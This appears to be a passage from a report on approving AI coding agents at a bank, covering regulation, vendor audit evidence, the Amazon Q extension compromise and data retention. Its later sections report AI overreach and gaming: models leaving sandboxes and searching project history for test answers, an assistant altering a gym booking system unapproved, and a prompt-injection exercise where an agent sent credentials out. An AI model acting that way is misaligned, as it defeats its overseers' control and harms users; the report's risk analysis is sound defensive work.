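The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. As a regulation, it has direct legal force in every member state, and national authorities can penalise breaches. Its definition of an ICT service covers digital services that a supplier provides continuously through computer systems. A subscription to a hosted coding model fits that definition, although DORA does not single out AI.

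Two of its duties would apply to the payments team straight away. The bank must list the supplier in a register of all its ICT service contracts, and the contract must contain certain terms, including where the supplier processes data and how it will help if an incident occurs. The bank must also record, test, assess and approve changes to its systems in a controlled way, including repairs, whether a developer or an agent makes them.

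The stricter contract terms, such as full audit rights and an exit plan, apply when the service supports a "critical or important function". Payments would clearly qualify, but whether a coding agent supports them in this sense is debatable. If the supplier went offline, payments would continue and developers would work more slowly, which suggests that the agent isn't critical. But the agent also changes the payment software, and a bad change could stop payments. The more freely the agent can change live software, the harder it is to justify classifying it as non-critical. The bank should record its reasoning either way.

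In Britain, binding operational resilience rules from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority require a bank to identify the important business services its customers depend on and decide how much disruption each could tolerate. Since March 2025, the bank has also had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible circumstances. The PRA's supervisory statement on outsourcing and other third-party arrangements, SS2/21, adds expectations about suppliers.

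If developers normally use a coding agent to diagnose faults, an outage at its supplier during a payments failure could delay the repair. The bank would need people who can still do the work without the agent. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are already pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of advances in AI.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issues legally binding notices and non-binding guidelines, but how well a bank follows the guidelines can affect MAS's assessment of the bank's risk. In November 2025 MAS published draft guidelines on AI risk management that cover generative AI and agents. Under the draft, a bank would identify where it uses AI, keep an inventory of those uses, assess how material each one is and apply controls to match. A coding agent with access to payments software would belong in that inventory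 even though customers never see it.

### Authorisation in the US government

US federal agencies have less freedom than banks to choose their security framework. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires them to protect their systems and follow NIST's mandatory standards. An authorising official approves a system by signing its authorisation to operate.

The controls come from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and enhancements in 20 families. An agency rates each system low, moderate or high according to the harm a failure could do, then starts with the matching set of controls and adjusts it. Many of the controls apply to a coding agent as written. AC-6 requires least privilege, AC-5 separates duties so that one person cannot misuse a process alone, CM-3 requires the agency to review and approve changes to the system, and AU-2 covers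 which events it logs. A bank may use the catalogue but does not have to.

If an agency does not meet its security requirements, its inspector general, who evaluates its security programme every year, can report the weakness. The authorising official can also withdraw the authorisation, which is the more immediate threat to a team that depends on the tool. The agency does not pay a fine.

A hosted model usually also has to go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which exists so that agencies do not each have to assess the same cloud service from scratch. In the traditional process, an independent assessor tests the service against controls drawn from SP 800-53, and the supplier puts the results in a package that agencies can reuse. Each agency still decides whether to use the service. Since 2025, FedRAMP has also been developing a faster route that relies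 more on automated evidence.

FedRAMP covers the cloud service, while the agency is responsible for its own laptops. With a terminal agent, the assessed service might include the model and the servers that store prompts, but the harness runs on a government machine under an employee's account. The agency must then authorise the harness, its settings and its access separately. A reviewer should also check which service the FedRAMP package covers, since an agency may be able to buy the same model through an authorised cloud provider or directly from a developer whose service is not authorised.

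NIST has begun to adapt its catalogue of controls to AI through overlays, which are ready-made selections of controls for one type of system. A concept paper in August 2025 proposed five, including one for single agents and another for systems of several agents. A concept paper or draft overlay is not binding, so an agency that wants to rely on one should check its status on the day of the review. Until a final overlay covers its kind of agent, the agency can use the ordinary controls and explain how it applied them.

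### The joint guidance of six cyber agencies

The most specific government advice on agents is the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies. One partner, the US National Security Agency (NSA), announced its release on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and mainly covers agents built on large language models.

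The agencies sort the risks into five classes. One class, privilege risks, comes from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's broad rights to approve payments, which appear in the logs as the work of a trusted agent. The deployment key on the payments developer's laptop creates the same kind of risk.

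Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. For example, a system may check a permission only at start-up and keep applying it after circumstances have changed. The payments team could create a similar fault by approving a command once and letting the agent repeat it indefinitely.

Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to make a test pass could similarly weaken the test.

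Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, where one error can spread. For instance, attackers may publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate one, so the payments team's package registry is a concern. Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace why something happened. If the payments agent uses the developer's account, the bank may be unable to tell from its records which of them took an action.

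These five classes overlap, and a single incident could involve all of them. They are useful as a checklist, but the agencies illustrate them with invented scenarios and do not estimate how often each occurs. The agencies also acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents' security are still developing and can miss critical problems. A reviewer therefore can't use the guidance to show that one class matters more than another at a particular bank.

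The agencies recommend introducing agents in phases. An organisation starts with a clearly defined, low-risk task and limited access, and gives the agent more access and independence only as people come to understand its limitations. It evaluates the agent continuously and removes access if something goes wrong. The payments team might first let the agent read the code and describe a possible fix. In the next phase the agent could edit a branch and run tests in a sandbox, and later it could open change requests. The bank should decide in advance what evidence would justify each step and what would lead it to reverse one, such as the agent trying to read files outside the repository.

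### Can work on production code be low-risk?

The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice rules out the payments team's request, because the software moves customers' money and its source code is sensitive.

The rest of the guidance suggests that agents are not strictly limited to low-risk work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before high-impact actions. They also recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. This advice would have little purpose if agents could do only low-risk work. The agencies do not specify the upper limit of low risk, so the bank has to set it.

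A bank can divide an AI agent's code repair into separate actions that carry different risks. Running a test on invented data does little harm if it goes wrong. An edit on a separate branch is easy to undo, and a change request has no effect on customers until someone merges and deploys it. Deployment is riskier because the bank may be unable to recover money that faulty code has sent to the wrong account. Letting an agent do everything except merge and deploy could therefore fit the agencies' advice on risk, provided that technical limits prevent it from doing either.

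Making every action reversible does not solve the problem of sensitivity, because the agent still reads the payments code and sends parts of it to the model's supplier, and nobody can recall a disclosure. The bank could move the fraud rules to a repository the agent cannot open, run a model on its own hardware or begin with less sensitive software. It is free to send the payments code to the supplier anyway, but that departs from the plain wording of the advice, so the risk owner should record why the contract and the technical limits make it acceptable.

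A small repair to a test can also hide a real fault in the software, which then reaches production after a colleague approves the repair. The work counts as low-risk only if the checks between the agent's branch and the live system can catch such a mistake. A bank that is unsure of its checks could start with a reporting tool that only its own staff use, where a bad repair would be an inconvenience.

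The table shows how the main rules would apply to the payments team's request. No bank or agency is subject to all of them, and the rows on federal authorisation would apply only if the team worked for a US government agency.

| Requirement | Legal force | Question for the payments team's request |
|---|---|---|
| US information security standards for banks | Binding; a compliance plan, then an enforceable order | Could the agent send real customer information to the supplier? |
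| US 36-hour incident rule | Binding | Would the bank discover what the agent had leaked in time to report it? |
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI | Could the repair change a fraud model that the guidance covers? |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | A resource for examiners; sets no expectations for banks | Has the bank written down what the agent may do and reach? |
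| APRA letter, April 2026 | Supervisory expectation, backed by binding standards | Is the agent in the inventory, with an owner and a security assessment? |
| DORA | Binding EU law | Is the supplier in the register, and does the repair go through change control? |
| UK operational resilience and outsourcing rules | Binding rules, with supervisory expectations on suppliers | Could the team repair a payments failure while the supplier was offline? |
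| MAS draft AI guidelines, November 2025 | Draft; MAS guidelines are not law but can affect its view of a bank | How material is the risk of an agent working on payments software? |
| Authorisation to operate and NIST SP 800-53 | Mandatory for US federal agencies; optional for banks | Which controls cover the laptop, and which official accepts the remaining risk? |
| FedRAMP | A federal process for assessing cloud services | Does the assessed service include the hosted model the team would use? |
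| Six-agency guidance on agents | Voluntary | Which actions are low-risk and reversible, and who approves the others? |
| Contracts with suppliers and clients | Binding on the parties; damages or termination | Do the terms allow this code to go to this model? |

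## What software vendors must already prove

The supplier of the payments team's agent probably has a vendor security package ready for the bank, because large customers have asked software companies for similar evidence for years. The package consists of auditors' reports, certificates, questionnaire answers and contract terms. Most of it describes the supplier's company and servers, which the bank needs to know about because its code would pass through those servers. The package contains much less about what the agent can do on a developer's laptop.

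Customers also tend to read the package less closely than they should. Many organisations file the main audit report without looking at it, according to *Subservice Organization Management* from ISACA, the professional body for IT auditors. APRA found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour.

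### The documents and what each leaves open

Outsiders produce only a few of these documents. The supplier writes most of the others, and some are promises in a contract.

| Document | Who produces it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An independent accounting firm | Whether the supplier's stated controls worked over a period | Anything outside the examined system or after the period |
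| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A certification body | The supplier has a working system for managing security risks | How well any single control works |
| Penetration test summary | Usually an outside testing firm | What skilled testers found when they attacked an agreed target | Other targets and later versions |
| Standard questionnaire (SIG or CAIQ) | The supplier's staff | The supplier's account of its own security | Whether the answers are true |
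| Software bill of materials | The supplier, usually with automated tools | The components and versions inside a release | Whether someone tampered with the release |
| Data processing terms | Lawyers, usually starting from the supplier's draft | What the supplier may do with personal data | Whether its systems comply, and often code that contains no personal data |
| Subcontractor list | The supplier | Which other firms handle customer data | How secure those firms are, and who supplies them |
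| Continuity plan | The supplier | How it intends to recover from an outage | Whether it would recover fast enough for this customer |
| Incident notice clause | Both parties, in the contract | When the supplier must report a breach | Breaches that the supplier has not noticed |
| Audit rights | Both parties, in the contract | What the customer or its regulator may inspect | What an inspection would find |
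| Exit plan | The customer, with the supplier's help | How the customer would retrieve its data and switch | Whether the switch works in practice |

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for the policies, processes, responsibilities and controls an organisation uses to manage security risks, according to the certification page for Kiro, a coding tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The certificate itself is short and easy to overrate. A reviewer learns more from the statement of applicability, in which the supplier lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving others out.

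The SIG and CAIQ questionnaires save suppliers from answering a different set of questions for every customer. Shared Assessments, an industry group, maintains the SIG, and the Cloud Security Alliance maintains the CAIQ for cloud services. A supplier can honestly answer that it gives staff only the access they need and still be wrong about one server. Reviewers should therefore pick the few answers on which their decision depends and ask for evidence. They should also watch for "CSA STAR Level 1" in a list of certificates, because it means only that the supplier has published its own CAIQ answers.

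A software bill of materials helps most after the purchase. If researchers find a flaw in a common open-source component, the bank can search its suppliers' lists to see which tools contain it and need an update. For a coding agent, the list usually covers the program on the laptop, while the model and the hosted service can change without a new list.

The reviewer should first check what a penetration test covered. Salesforce's *Qualified* page, for example, lists one test summary for the Qualified sales service and another for its AI sales agent. A supplier of coding tools may have tested only the website where customers manage their accounts, so the reviewer should ask whether the testers also attacked the coding agent.

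### How to read a SOC 2 report

SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a family of reports that accountants write under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president at the AICPA, stresses that a SOC 2 report is a licensed accountant's opinion, not a certification. The opinion carries the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. It may cover security alone or any combination of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two companies' SOC 2 reports may cover quite different things.

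A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on one date. For example, the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the auditor's opinion on a platform it runs as of 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a stated period. Customers usually ask for Type 2.

The report on Discourse (2026), a company that hosts online forums, is a good one to practise on, starting with the system boundary. The auditor, Schellman, examined the forum service against the security criteria only. It excluded the data centres and Amazon cloud servers on which the service runs, which auditors call a carve-out. The report lists the types of control that the companies running them should have, such as keeping unauthorised people away from the servers, but Schellman did not test those controls. In a report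 on a coding assistant, the carved-out company could be the one that runs the model, and the bank would then need that company's report too.

Reports also differ in the period they cover. Discourse's report covers a year, from June 2025 to May 2026, while the report on Windsor Group AG (2026), the company behind the data tool Windsor.ai, covers only three months. *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), by the audit firm Plante Moran, gives six to 12 months as the common range. Both companies' reports are Type 2, but in three months an auditor would probably see a quarterly control operate only once.

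Reports also go out of date. A bank that read the Discourse report in December 2026 would have no audited evidence for the previous six months. Suppliers often fill such a gap with a bridge letter, a useful but unaudited statement from their own management about whether anything important has changed since the audited period ended.

The exceptions are controls that did not work as described. Schellman found that Discourse's staff had missed two of the four quarterly reviews of who had access to its systems, and two of the four reviews of physical access to the data centres. Schellman still gave a clean opinion, because it had to judge only whether the controls met the security commitments "in all material respects". Discourse's management replied that it had since set up automatic alerts for overdue reviews, but the auditor's opinion does not cover that reply.

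A missed access review need not deter a customer. Plante Moran says that a perfect report doesn't really exist and would be no better than a transparent one. But if the supplier stored the bank's prompts, a missed review could mean that a former employee could still open them. The reviewer should ask whether the supplier later did the missed review and whether it found any access it should have removed.

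The last thing to look for is the list of controls left to the customer, which auditors call complementary user entity controls. The auditor's opinion on Windsor Group AG holds only if customers also operated these controls effectively. For a coding assistant, the bank might have to remove leavers' accounts, require a second login factor and limit what each user can do, and the supplier will not check whether it has done so.

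All of this depends on the auditor having done the work. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes compliance software vendors that promise results within weeks or even hours and use networks of accounting firms to sign the reports. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, which competes with such firms, says any five of their reports can be identical apart from the client's logo. Rushed auditors may also rely too much on asking staff about a control, which the PCAOB ranks as the weakest kind of evidence.

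The AICPA has changed how it inspects these firms in response to the problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that, where the risk looks high, peer reviewers may now compare about five of a firm's reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewers will probably conclude that the work did not meet professional standards. In March 2026, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* reported a whistleblower's still unproven claim that the start-up Delve had fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A bank can protect itself with little effort by checking the auditor's licence and latest peer review.

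### Why a clean report tells the bank little about the laptop

Suppose the supplier of the payments team's agent sends a SOC 2 report with no exceptions. The report could be good evidence that the supplier limits which employees can open stored prompts and reviews changes to its servers, but it would not cover the bank's laptop. A prompt injection could lead the agent to send the developer's cloud credentials to a stranger even if every control in the report worked.

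AWS makes a similar division for its own tools. *Data protection in Amazon Q Developer*, AWS's guidance for its coding assistant, recommends that customers protect their account credentials, give each user only the permissions the job requires and log what users do, all of which the bank has to do itself.

The program on the laptop can also have flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed one in the software behind Amazon Q Developer's editor plugins. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. An audit of the hosted service would be unlikely to find this, because the flaw was in how the plugin handled files on the developer's machine.

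Reviewers can misjudge which product a certification covers, even when both products are hosted. Defra's *Amazon Q Developer*, a now-deprecated review by the British environment department, listed SOC compliance as achieved on the grounds that it was confirmed for Amazon Q Business and "likely applies to Q Developer". Q Business is a different product, which answers questions from a company's documents. AWS announced its SOC compliance in *Amazon Q Business is now SOC compliant* (2024). Defra's page also described Q Developer as in scope for ISO 27001 in one place and not yet listed in another.

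The reviewer can settle such questions by finding the exact product name in the auditor's report or on the supplier's current list of certified services. Even if the product is listed, a new feature may not have been audited. AWS treats generally available features of a covered service as in scope unless it excludes them, and they are tested "at the next opportunity for assessment". If a supplier with this policy added an agent mode to a completion tool in the month after an audit, the mode could be in scope for most of a year before an auditor examined it.

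### The compromised Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 an attacker put malicious code into an official release of the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. Five months earlier, AWS had passed an audit of its security management with no findings, and the auditors had reissued its certificates, including ISO/IEC 27001, on 19 February (Ravasa and Parulekar, *2025 ISO and CSA STAR certificates now available with four additional services*). AWS News Feed's 2025 item of the same title lists Amazon Q Developer among the added services.

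The attack began in AWS's build system. The extension's source code was in a public repository, where outsiders can propose changes. AWS's bulletin on the build service (2025) explains that proposed code could run automatically in an environment that held an access token for the repository. The attacker used a proposed change to extract the token. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token was "inappropriately scoped" and let the attacker write directly to the repository. The next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included the attacker's code.

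AWS's controls failed to stop that version from reaching users, but a syntax error by the attacker kept the malicious code from running. AWS says the code therefore changed nothing in its services or in customers' systems. The company replaced the token, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and told customers to stop using every copy of 1.84.0.

AWS's first notice, copied at thenote.app as *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), describes an attempted change aimed at how Q Developer's command-line tool executes commands, and states that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". AWS updated the bulletin two days after publication. The later text gave customers more reason to act, because it made clear that the malicious code had reached their machines. Early incident notices are often incomplete, so a contract should require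 the supplier to send corrections as well as the first warning.

An incident like this can happen even when the certificate is genuine. Auditors of a management system check whether the organisation has a sound way of finding and treating risks, and they can look at only a sample of its settings, so they can easily miss one token with too much access. After the incident, AWS passed another audit with no findings, according to its *2025 ISO and CSA STAR certificates are now available*. The June 2026 list of covered services in AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* includes Amazon Q Developer and CodeBuild, the build service that exposed the token.

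Most of the other documents would not have helped either. A bill of materials lists third-party components, but the attacker had changed the product's own code. A penetration test of the hosted service would have tested something else. A reviewer might have learnt more by asking how code gets from the public repository into a release, which accounts can write to that repository and whether a person approves each release.

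Build systems are also hard to fix completely. In July 2025 AWS advised customers to prevent automatic builds of code changes proposed by untrusted people, for example by using a filter that admits only trusted users. AWS (2026) disclosed that some of its own repositories used such a filter, but the filter's patterns were loose enough for an outsider to get past. AWS fixed the main fault within 48 hours and found no sign that anyone other than the researchers had exploited it.

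A customer can limit the damage from a bad release by holding back new versions of an extension for a few days and keeping an inventory of what is installed. With an inventory, a bank could have found and removed version 1.84.0 quickly. However, holding back new versions also delays security fixes, such as the one for the plugin flaw of June 2026. The bank could delay updates by default and let its security staff release urgent fixes at once.

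### What the supplier may keep and train on

Reviewers need some evidence about a coding assistant that they rarely need for ordinary software. First, they need to know what happens to the prompts and code that the assistant sends to the supplier. A supplier that promises not to train on this material may still store it, and stored code can leak.

Whether a vendor may use a customer's code to improve its service often depends on the kind of account. According to Slack's app directory, AWS may use questions and answers from the free tier of Amazon Q Developer to improve the service, but does not use content from the paid Pro tier. A bank that approves "Amazon Q Developer" without naming the tier has not settled whether AWS may use its code this way.

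The table compares the business terms that three other suppliers published in 2025. Suppliers revise these terms often, so a reviewer should save a dated copy of the current version and check it against the signed contract.

| Tool and account | Training on the customer's code | Storage of prompts and output |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, Business or Enterprise | No | None for completion and chat in the editor; 28 days for most other uses |
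| Claude Code, under Anthropic's commercial terms | No, unless the customer opts in | 30 days as standard; none on the supplier's servers under a zero-retention arrangement |
| OpenAI Codex, through ChatGPT Enterprise or the API | No, unless the customer opts in | Administrators set the period in ChatGPT Enterprise; up to 30 days in the API's misuse logs, with zero retention for approved customers |

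All three suppliers promised not to train on business customers' code by default, so storage was the more important difference. The reviewer should also ask about each way of using a product, because under Copilot's terms a developer who moved from chat in the editor to another version of Copilot could go from no storage to 28 days of storage without changing supplier or contract.

Claude Code also kept session records on the user's computer for 30 days by default, and zero retention at Anthropic would not remove them. If the payments agent had read a database password during a session, the password could remain in one of these files, so the bank would have to shorten the retention period or protect the file.

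The largest gap was between business and personal accounts. In autumn 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let it train on people's chats and coding sessions unless they opted out, and keep the data for up to five years if they allowed training. A payments developer who signed in with a personal subscription would have put the bank's code under those terms, even if the bank had a strict contract. The bank can prevent this by restricting the tool to company accounts.

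Published retention periods also have exceptions. Suppliers may keep material for longer if their misuse filters flag it or a court requires it. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve data it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero retention. For sensitive code, a supplier that never stores prompts is therefore safer than one that promises to delete them later.

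The reviewer should ask where the supplier processes prompts as well as where it stores them. A supplier may store data in the European Union and still send each request to a model in the United States when European servers are busy. Support staff in a third country may also be able to open the logs. The contract should cover storage, processing and support access, because a promise about "data residency" may apply only to storage.

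### Model changes, connectors and adversarial tests

After a supplier replaces a hosted model, the agent may run different commands for the same task. The bank should therefore ask for notice before the supplier changes the model, the agent's default permissions or the list of companies that handle prompts, so that the risk owner has time to decide whether to review the approval again.

Extensions add functions to an editor or agent, and connectors let an agent use other systems, such as a ticket database. Outside developers write many of them, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that unvetted components may bring more privileges than anyone intended. They add that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions, so a misleading description could lead an agent to use the wrong connector. The supplier should be able to explain who may publish extensions,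 how it checks updates and whether the bank can restrict its developers to an approved list.

Adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make an agent misbehave, come closest to evidence about the agent itself. In *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, Moras argues that customers can learn a lot from existing security certificates about how a supplier protects data, but less about what an agent does when someone asks it to expose a secret. The argument is sound, although Moras works for Cursor, which makes a coding tool and has an interest in promoting its new certificate.

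AIUC-1 certification combines an audit of the supplier's controls with attacks on the product. Testers ran Cursor's editor and cloud agents through several thousand scenarios in two rounds, checking for risks such as unsafe commands, deleted data and exposed secrets. To keep the certificate, Cursor must repeat the tests at least once a quarter and have a full audit every year.

Moras reports that Cursor passed but does not give the number of failures, so a bank should read the detailed report that Cursor offers to customers. The testers used a "representative enterprise configuration", so the result may no longer apply if the bank switches off a safeguard or adds a connector that was not in that configuration. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

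The bank can commission a test of its own setup. *AI Security in Financial Services* (Brauchler, 2026) recommends using testers who know how the system works inside. They should check that it blocks unauthorised actions and that its records show how each decision came about. Brauchler's employer, NCC Group, sells such tests. For the payments team, it would be useful to plant a harmless fake credential on a test laptop and see whether text in a ticket could lead the agent to send the credential out.

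### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is roughly the AI equivalent of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles and processes for developing, providing or using AI responsibly. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, consider their effects on people and society, and keep improving how it manages them. A certification body checks whether the organisation meets these requirements within a stated scope.

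The certificate therefore applies to the organisation's management and does not guarantee that a particular model or agent is safe. A certified supplier could still release an agent that obeys a hidden instruction, provided the supplier had assessed that risk and had a process for dealing with it. The scope also needs checking, because a company may hold the certificate for the AI it uses internally but not for the coding agent it sells.

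The payments team would have reason to expect a certified supplier to be able to answer detailed questions, such as who approves a new model and what happens after a failed safety test. If the supplier can't answer them, the reviewer should trust the certificate less.

### Where contracts fall behind

Contracts often provide the weakest evidence. APRA found that financial firms' contracts with AI suppliers had often not kept up with how the firms used AI. It saw little sign of specific clauses on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes in how suppliers handle data. Some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and few had tested how they would leave or replace a critical provider.

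APRA also found that firms could not see far up the supply chain. Many software products and developer tools now contain AI from other companies, so the customer may not know which model it is using, what data the model was trained on or which other companies receive the prompts. Companies that supply a customer's supplier are often called fourth parties, and APRA expects firms to include them when mapping the whole chain. For a coding agent, that means tracing a prompt from the laptop through the tool's maker and any cloud provider to the company that runs the model.

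The US 36-hour rule also requires banks' service providers to warn them of an incident as soon as possible, but only if it disrupts covered services for four hours or more. A thief could copy a bank's source code from a supplier without disrupting any service. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report any suspected exposure of the bank's code or prompts within a set number of hours.

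Audit rights are harder to get. A large AI company is unlikely to let every customer inspect its offices, and a small bank has little power to insist. Several banks can share one audit, or a bank can accept independent reports and keep the right to ask questions after an incident. If the company refuses even that, the bank can use the agent on less sensitive code.

A coding agent should be easier to leave than a payment system, because the bank's code stays in its own repository. The bank would mainly lose its permission settings, its connectors and its developers' familiarity with the tool. It could test its exit plan by having the payments team work for a week with another approved tool or with none. The bank should also confirm that the supplier will delete stored prompts when the contract ends.

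### How clients pass these duties to IT services firms

A bank that hires an IT services firm usually copies its own obligations into the firm's contract, in what lawyers call flow-down clauses. The firm may have to report incidents within a day, keep data in certain countries, accept audits and ask permission before it uses a subcontractor. Under European data protection law, a company that processes personal data for a client must get the client's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, and must hold that processor to the same data protection obligations.

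A coding agent can put an IT services firm in breach of contract without anyone noticing. Suppose the firm maintains part of the hypothetical bank's payments software, and one of its developers starts using a hosted agent. The agent's supplier now receives the bank's code and may count as a subcontractor. If the firm has promised to notify the bank of security incidents within 24 hours, but the supplier has promised to notify the firm only "without undue delay", the firm may be unable to keep its promise.

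The firm's SOC 2 report may not reveal the problem, since the developer's tools could be outside the report's scope. The bank should ask the firm which coding assistants its staff use on the bank's work, under which accounts and with which models. The bank could also buy the assistant licences itself and require the firm's developers to use the assistant inside the bank's environment. The bank would then contract directly with the assistant's supplier, and the firm would be responsible for one fewer supplier.

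## Why a capable model is not accepted as a control

The hypothetical bank can learn little from the supplier's documents about what an agent would do on the payments developer's laptop. The payments team could argue, with some justification, that this no longer matters much because the newest models are careful enough to work there without many restrictions.

### The argument from capability

Set out in full, the team's argument has four premises:

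1. A coding agent does harm when it makes a mistake, goes beyond its task or follows an attacker's instructions.
2. Newer models do all of these things less often than older ones.
3. The usual safeguard is a developer who approves each command, and a good model may judge a command better than a tired developer does.
4. Restrictions slow the work down and can push developers towards tools that the bank cannot see.

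The team concludes that the bank should relax its restrictions as models improve, and that a good enough model could replace most of them.

Anthropic's experience gives this some support. *How we contain Claude across products*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, reports that a year earlier the company's engineers would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. They now do so routinely, and Anthropic's developers get more done as a result. The third premise is plausible too, because people who approve a long series of commands pay less and less attention to each one.

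More capable models make fewer ordinary mistakes, but it is less clear that they overreach less. Anthropic observes that they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its models have left a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discusses a news report about an Australian case in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval so it could reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A weaker assistant would probably have told its user that booking had not opened yet.

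### The chance of failure and the blast radius

Even if all four premises were true, they would mostly concern how often an agent does harm, and the bank also needs to know how much harm one could do. Anthropic likewise divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and its blast radius, the most damage a failure could do with the access available. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the blast radius grows as agents become more capable and get more access.

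A safer model can leave a bank worse off if the bank gives it more access. In an invented example, an older model causes harm in one task in 1,000 but can reach only a separate branch of the code, where cleaning up costs £10,000. The expected loss is £10 per task. A newer model causes harm in only one task in 10,000, so the bank trusts it with the production deployment key, and a bad release could now cost £10 million. The expected loss rises to £1,000 per task.

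Averages also hide the fact that one bad release could stop customers' payments for a day. The head of payments needs to think about this most, because the bank can pay for many small clean-ups out of its normal budget.

The deployment key gives access to the same live system whichever model is running, so a better model does not limit that access. Anthropic applied this reasoning to its own products in April 2026, when it decided that the blast radius of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too high to release the model, even though Anthropic's models were behaving better on most tests.

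### What the Opus 4.7 attack figures measure

The chance that a capable model will fail is still too large for a bank to ignore, which weakens the case for accepting the model as a control. Anthropic reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan that measures how easily prompt injection takes control of an agent. About 0.1 per cent of single attempts succeeded, but when attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt them as they went, they succeeded about 5 to 6 per cent of the time.

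If each attempt independently had exactly a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. The measured figure is lower, which is surprising because adapting should help the attacker. Rounding could explain the whole gap, since a true rate of 0.055 per cent also rounds to 0.1 per cent and would give about 5.4 per cent after 100 attempts.

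Differences between targets could also explain it. Suppose that 7 scenarios in every 100 were vulnerable, and that each attempt on those had a 1 in 70 chance of success. The average success rate per attempt would still be 0.1 per cent, but making 100 attempts on each scenario would succeed in only about 5.3 per cent of them, because no attempt would work on the other 93. This would be dangerous for a bank with a vulnerable set-up, since an attacker who found the weakness could keep returning to it.

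Neither figure predicts what a bank would lose. To estimate the number of incidents from a success rate, the bank would need to know how many planted instructions its agents will read. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, 1,000 planted instructions a year would lead to about one successful attack a year, and ten a year would lead to about one a century. The payments team has no way of knowing which estimate is closer, and the number of planted instructions could jump if criminals started to target banks' agents.

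The bank would then need to know how much harm each successful attack could do. Making an agent write a silly comment and making it leak a cloud credential may both count as successes in a test, but the bank's loss depends on what the agent can access. The benchmark's scenarios and tools also differ from the bank's, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

Copies of the same model also tend to share weaknesses. If a poisoned software package can mislead the payments team's agent, it can probably mislead the agents of every other team that downloads it. A bank with 500 agents could therefore have many incidents at once after years with none, and an average rate would not show this risk. Average rates are still useful for comparing models, and a reviewer should prefer a model that resists 99.9 per cent of attempts to one that resists 90 per cent.

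Anthropic has also measured how well one model checks another's work. In Claude Code's "auto mode", an automatic reviewer decides which commands can run without the developer's approval. It catches about 83 per cent of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted, before they run, so about 17 per cent still go ahead. It also wrongly blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. Anthropic presents the reviewer as one layer of defence inside a sandbox and warns against using it in place of a sandbox.

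### When the user supplies the attack

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 had a much worse result. A researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run a ready-made prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt contained an instruction for Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repeats of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

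Anthropic explains that its model's defences rely heavily on what the user intends. They can detect instructions in a web page or file that conflict with what the user wants, but here the request came through the user, so nothing looked wrong. The company adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. Limits on network access and on the files Claude could open would have stopped the theft regardless of how the model responded.

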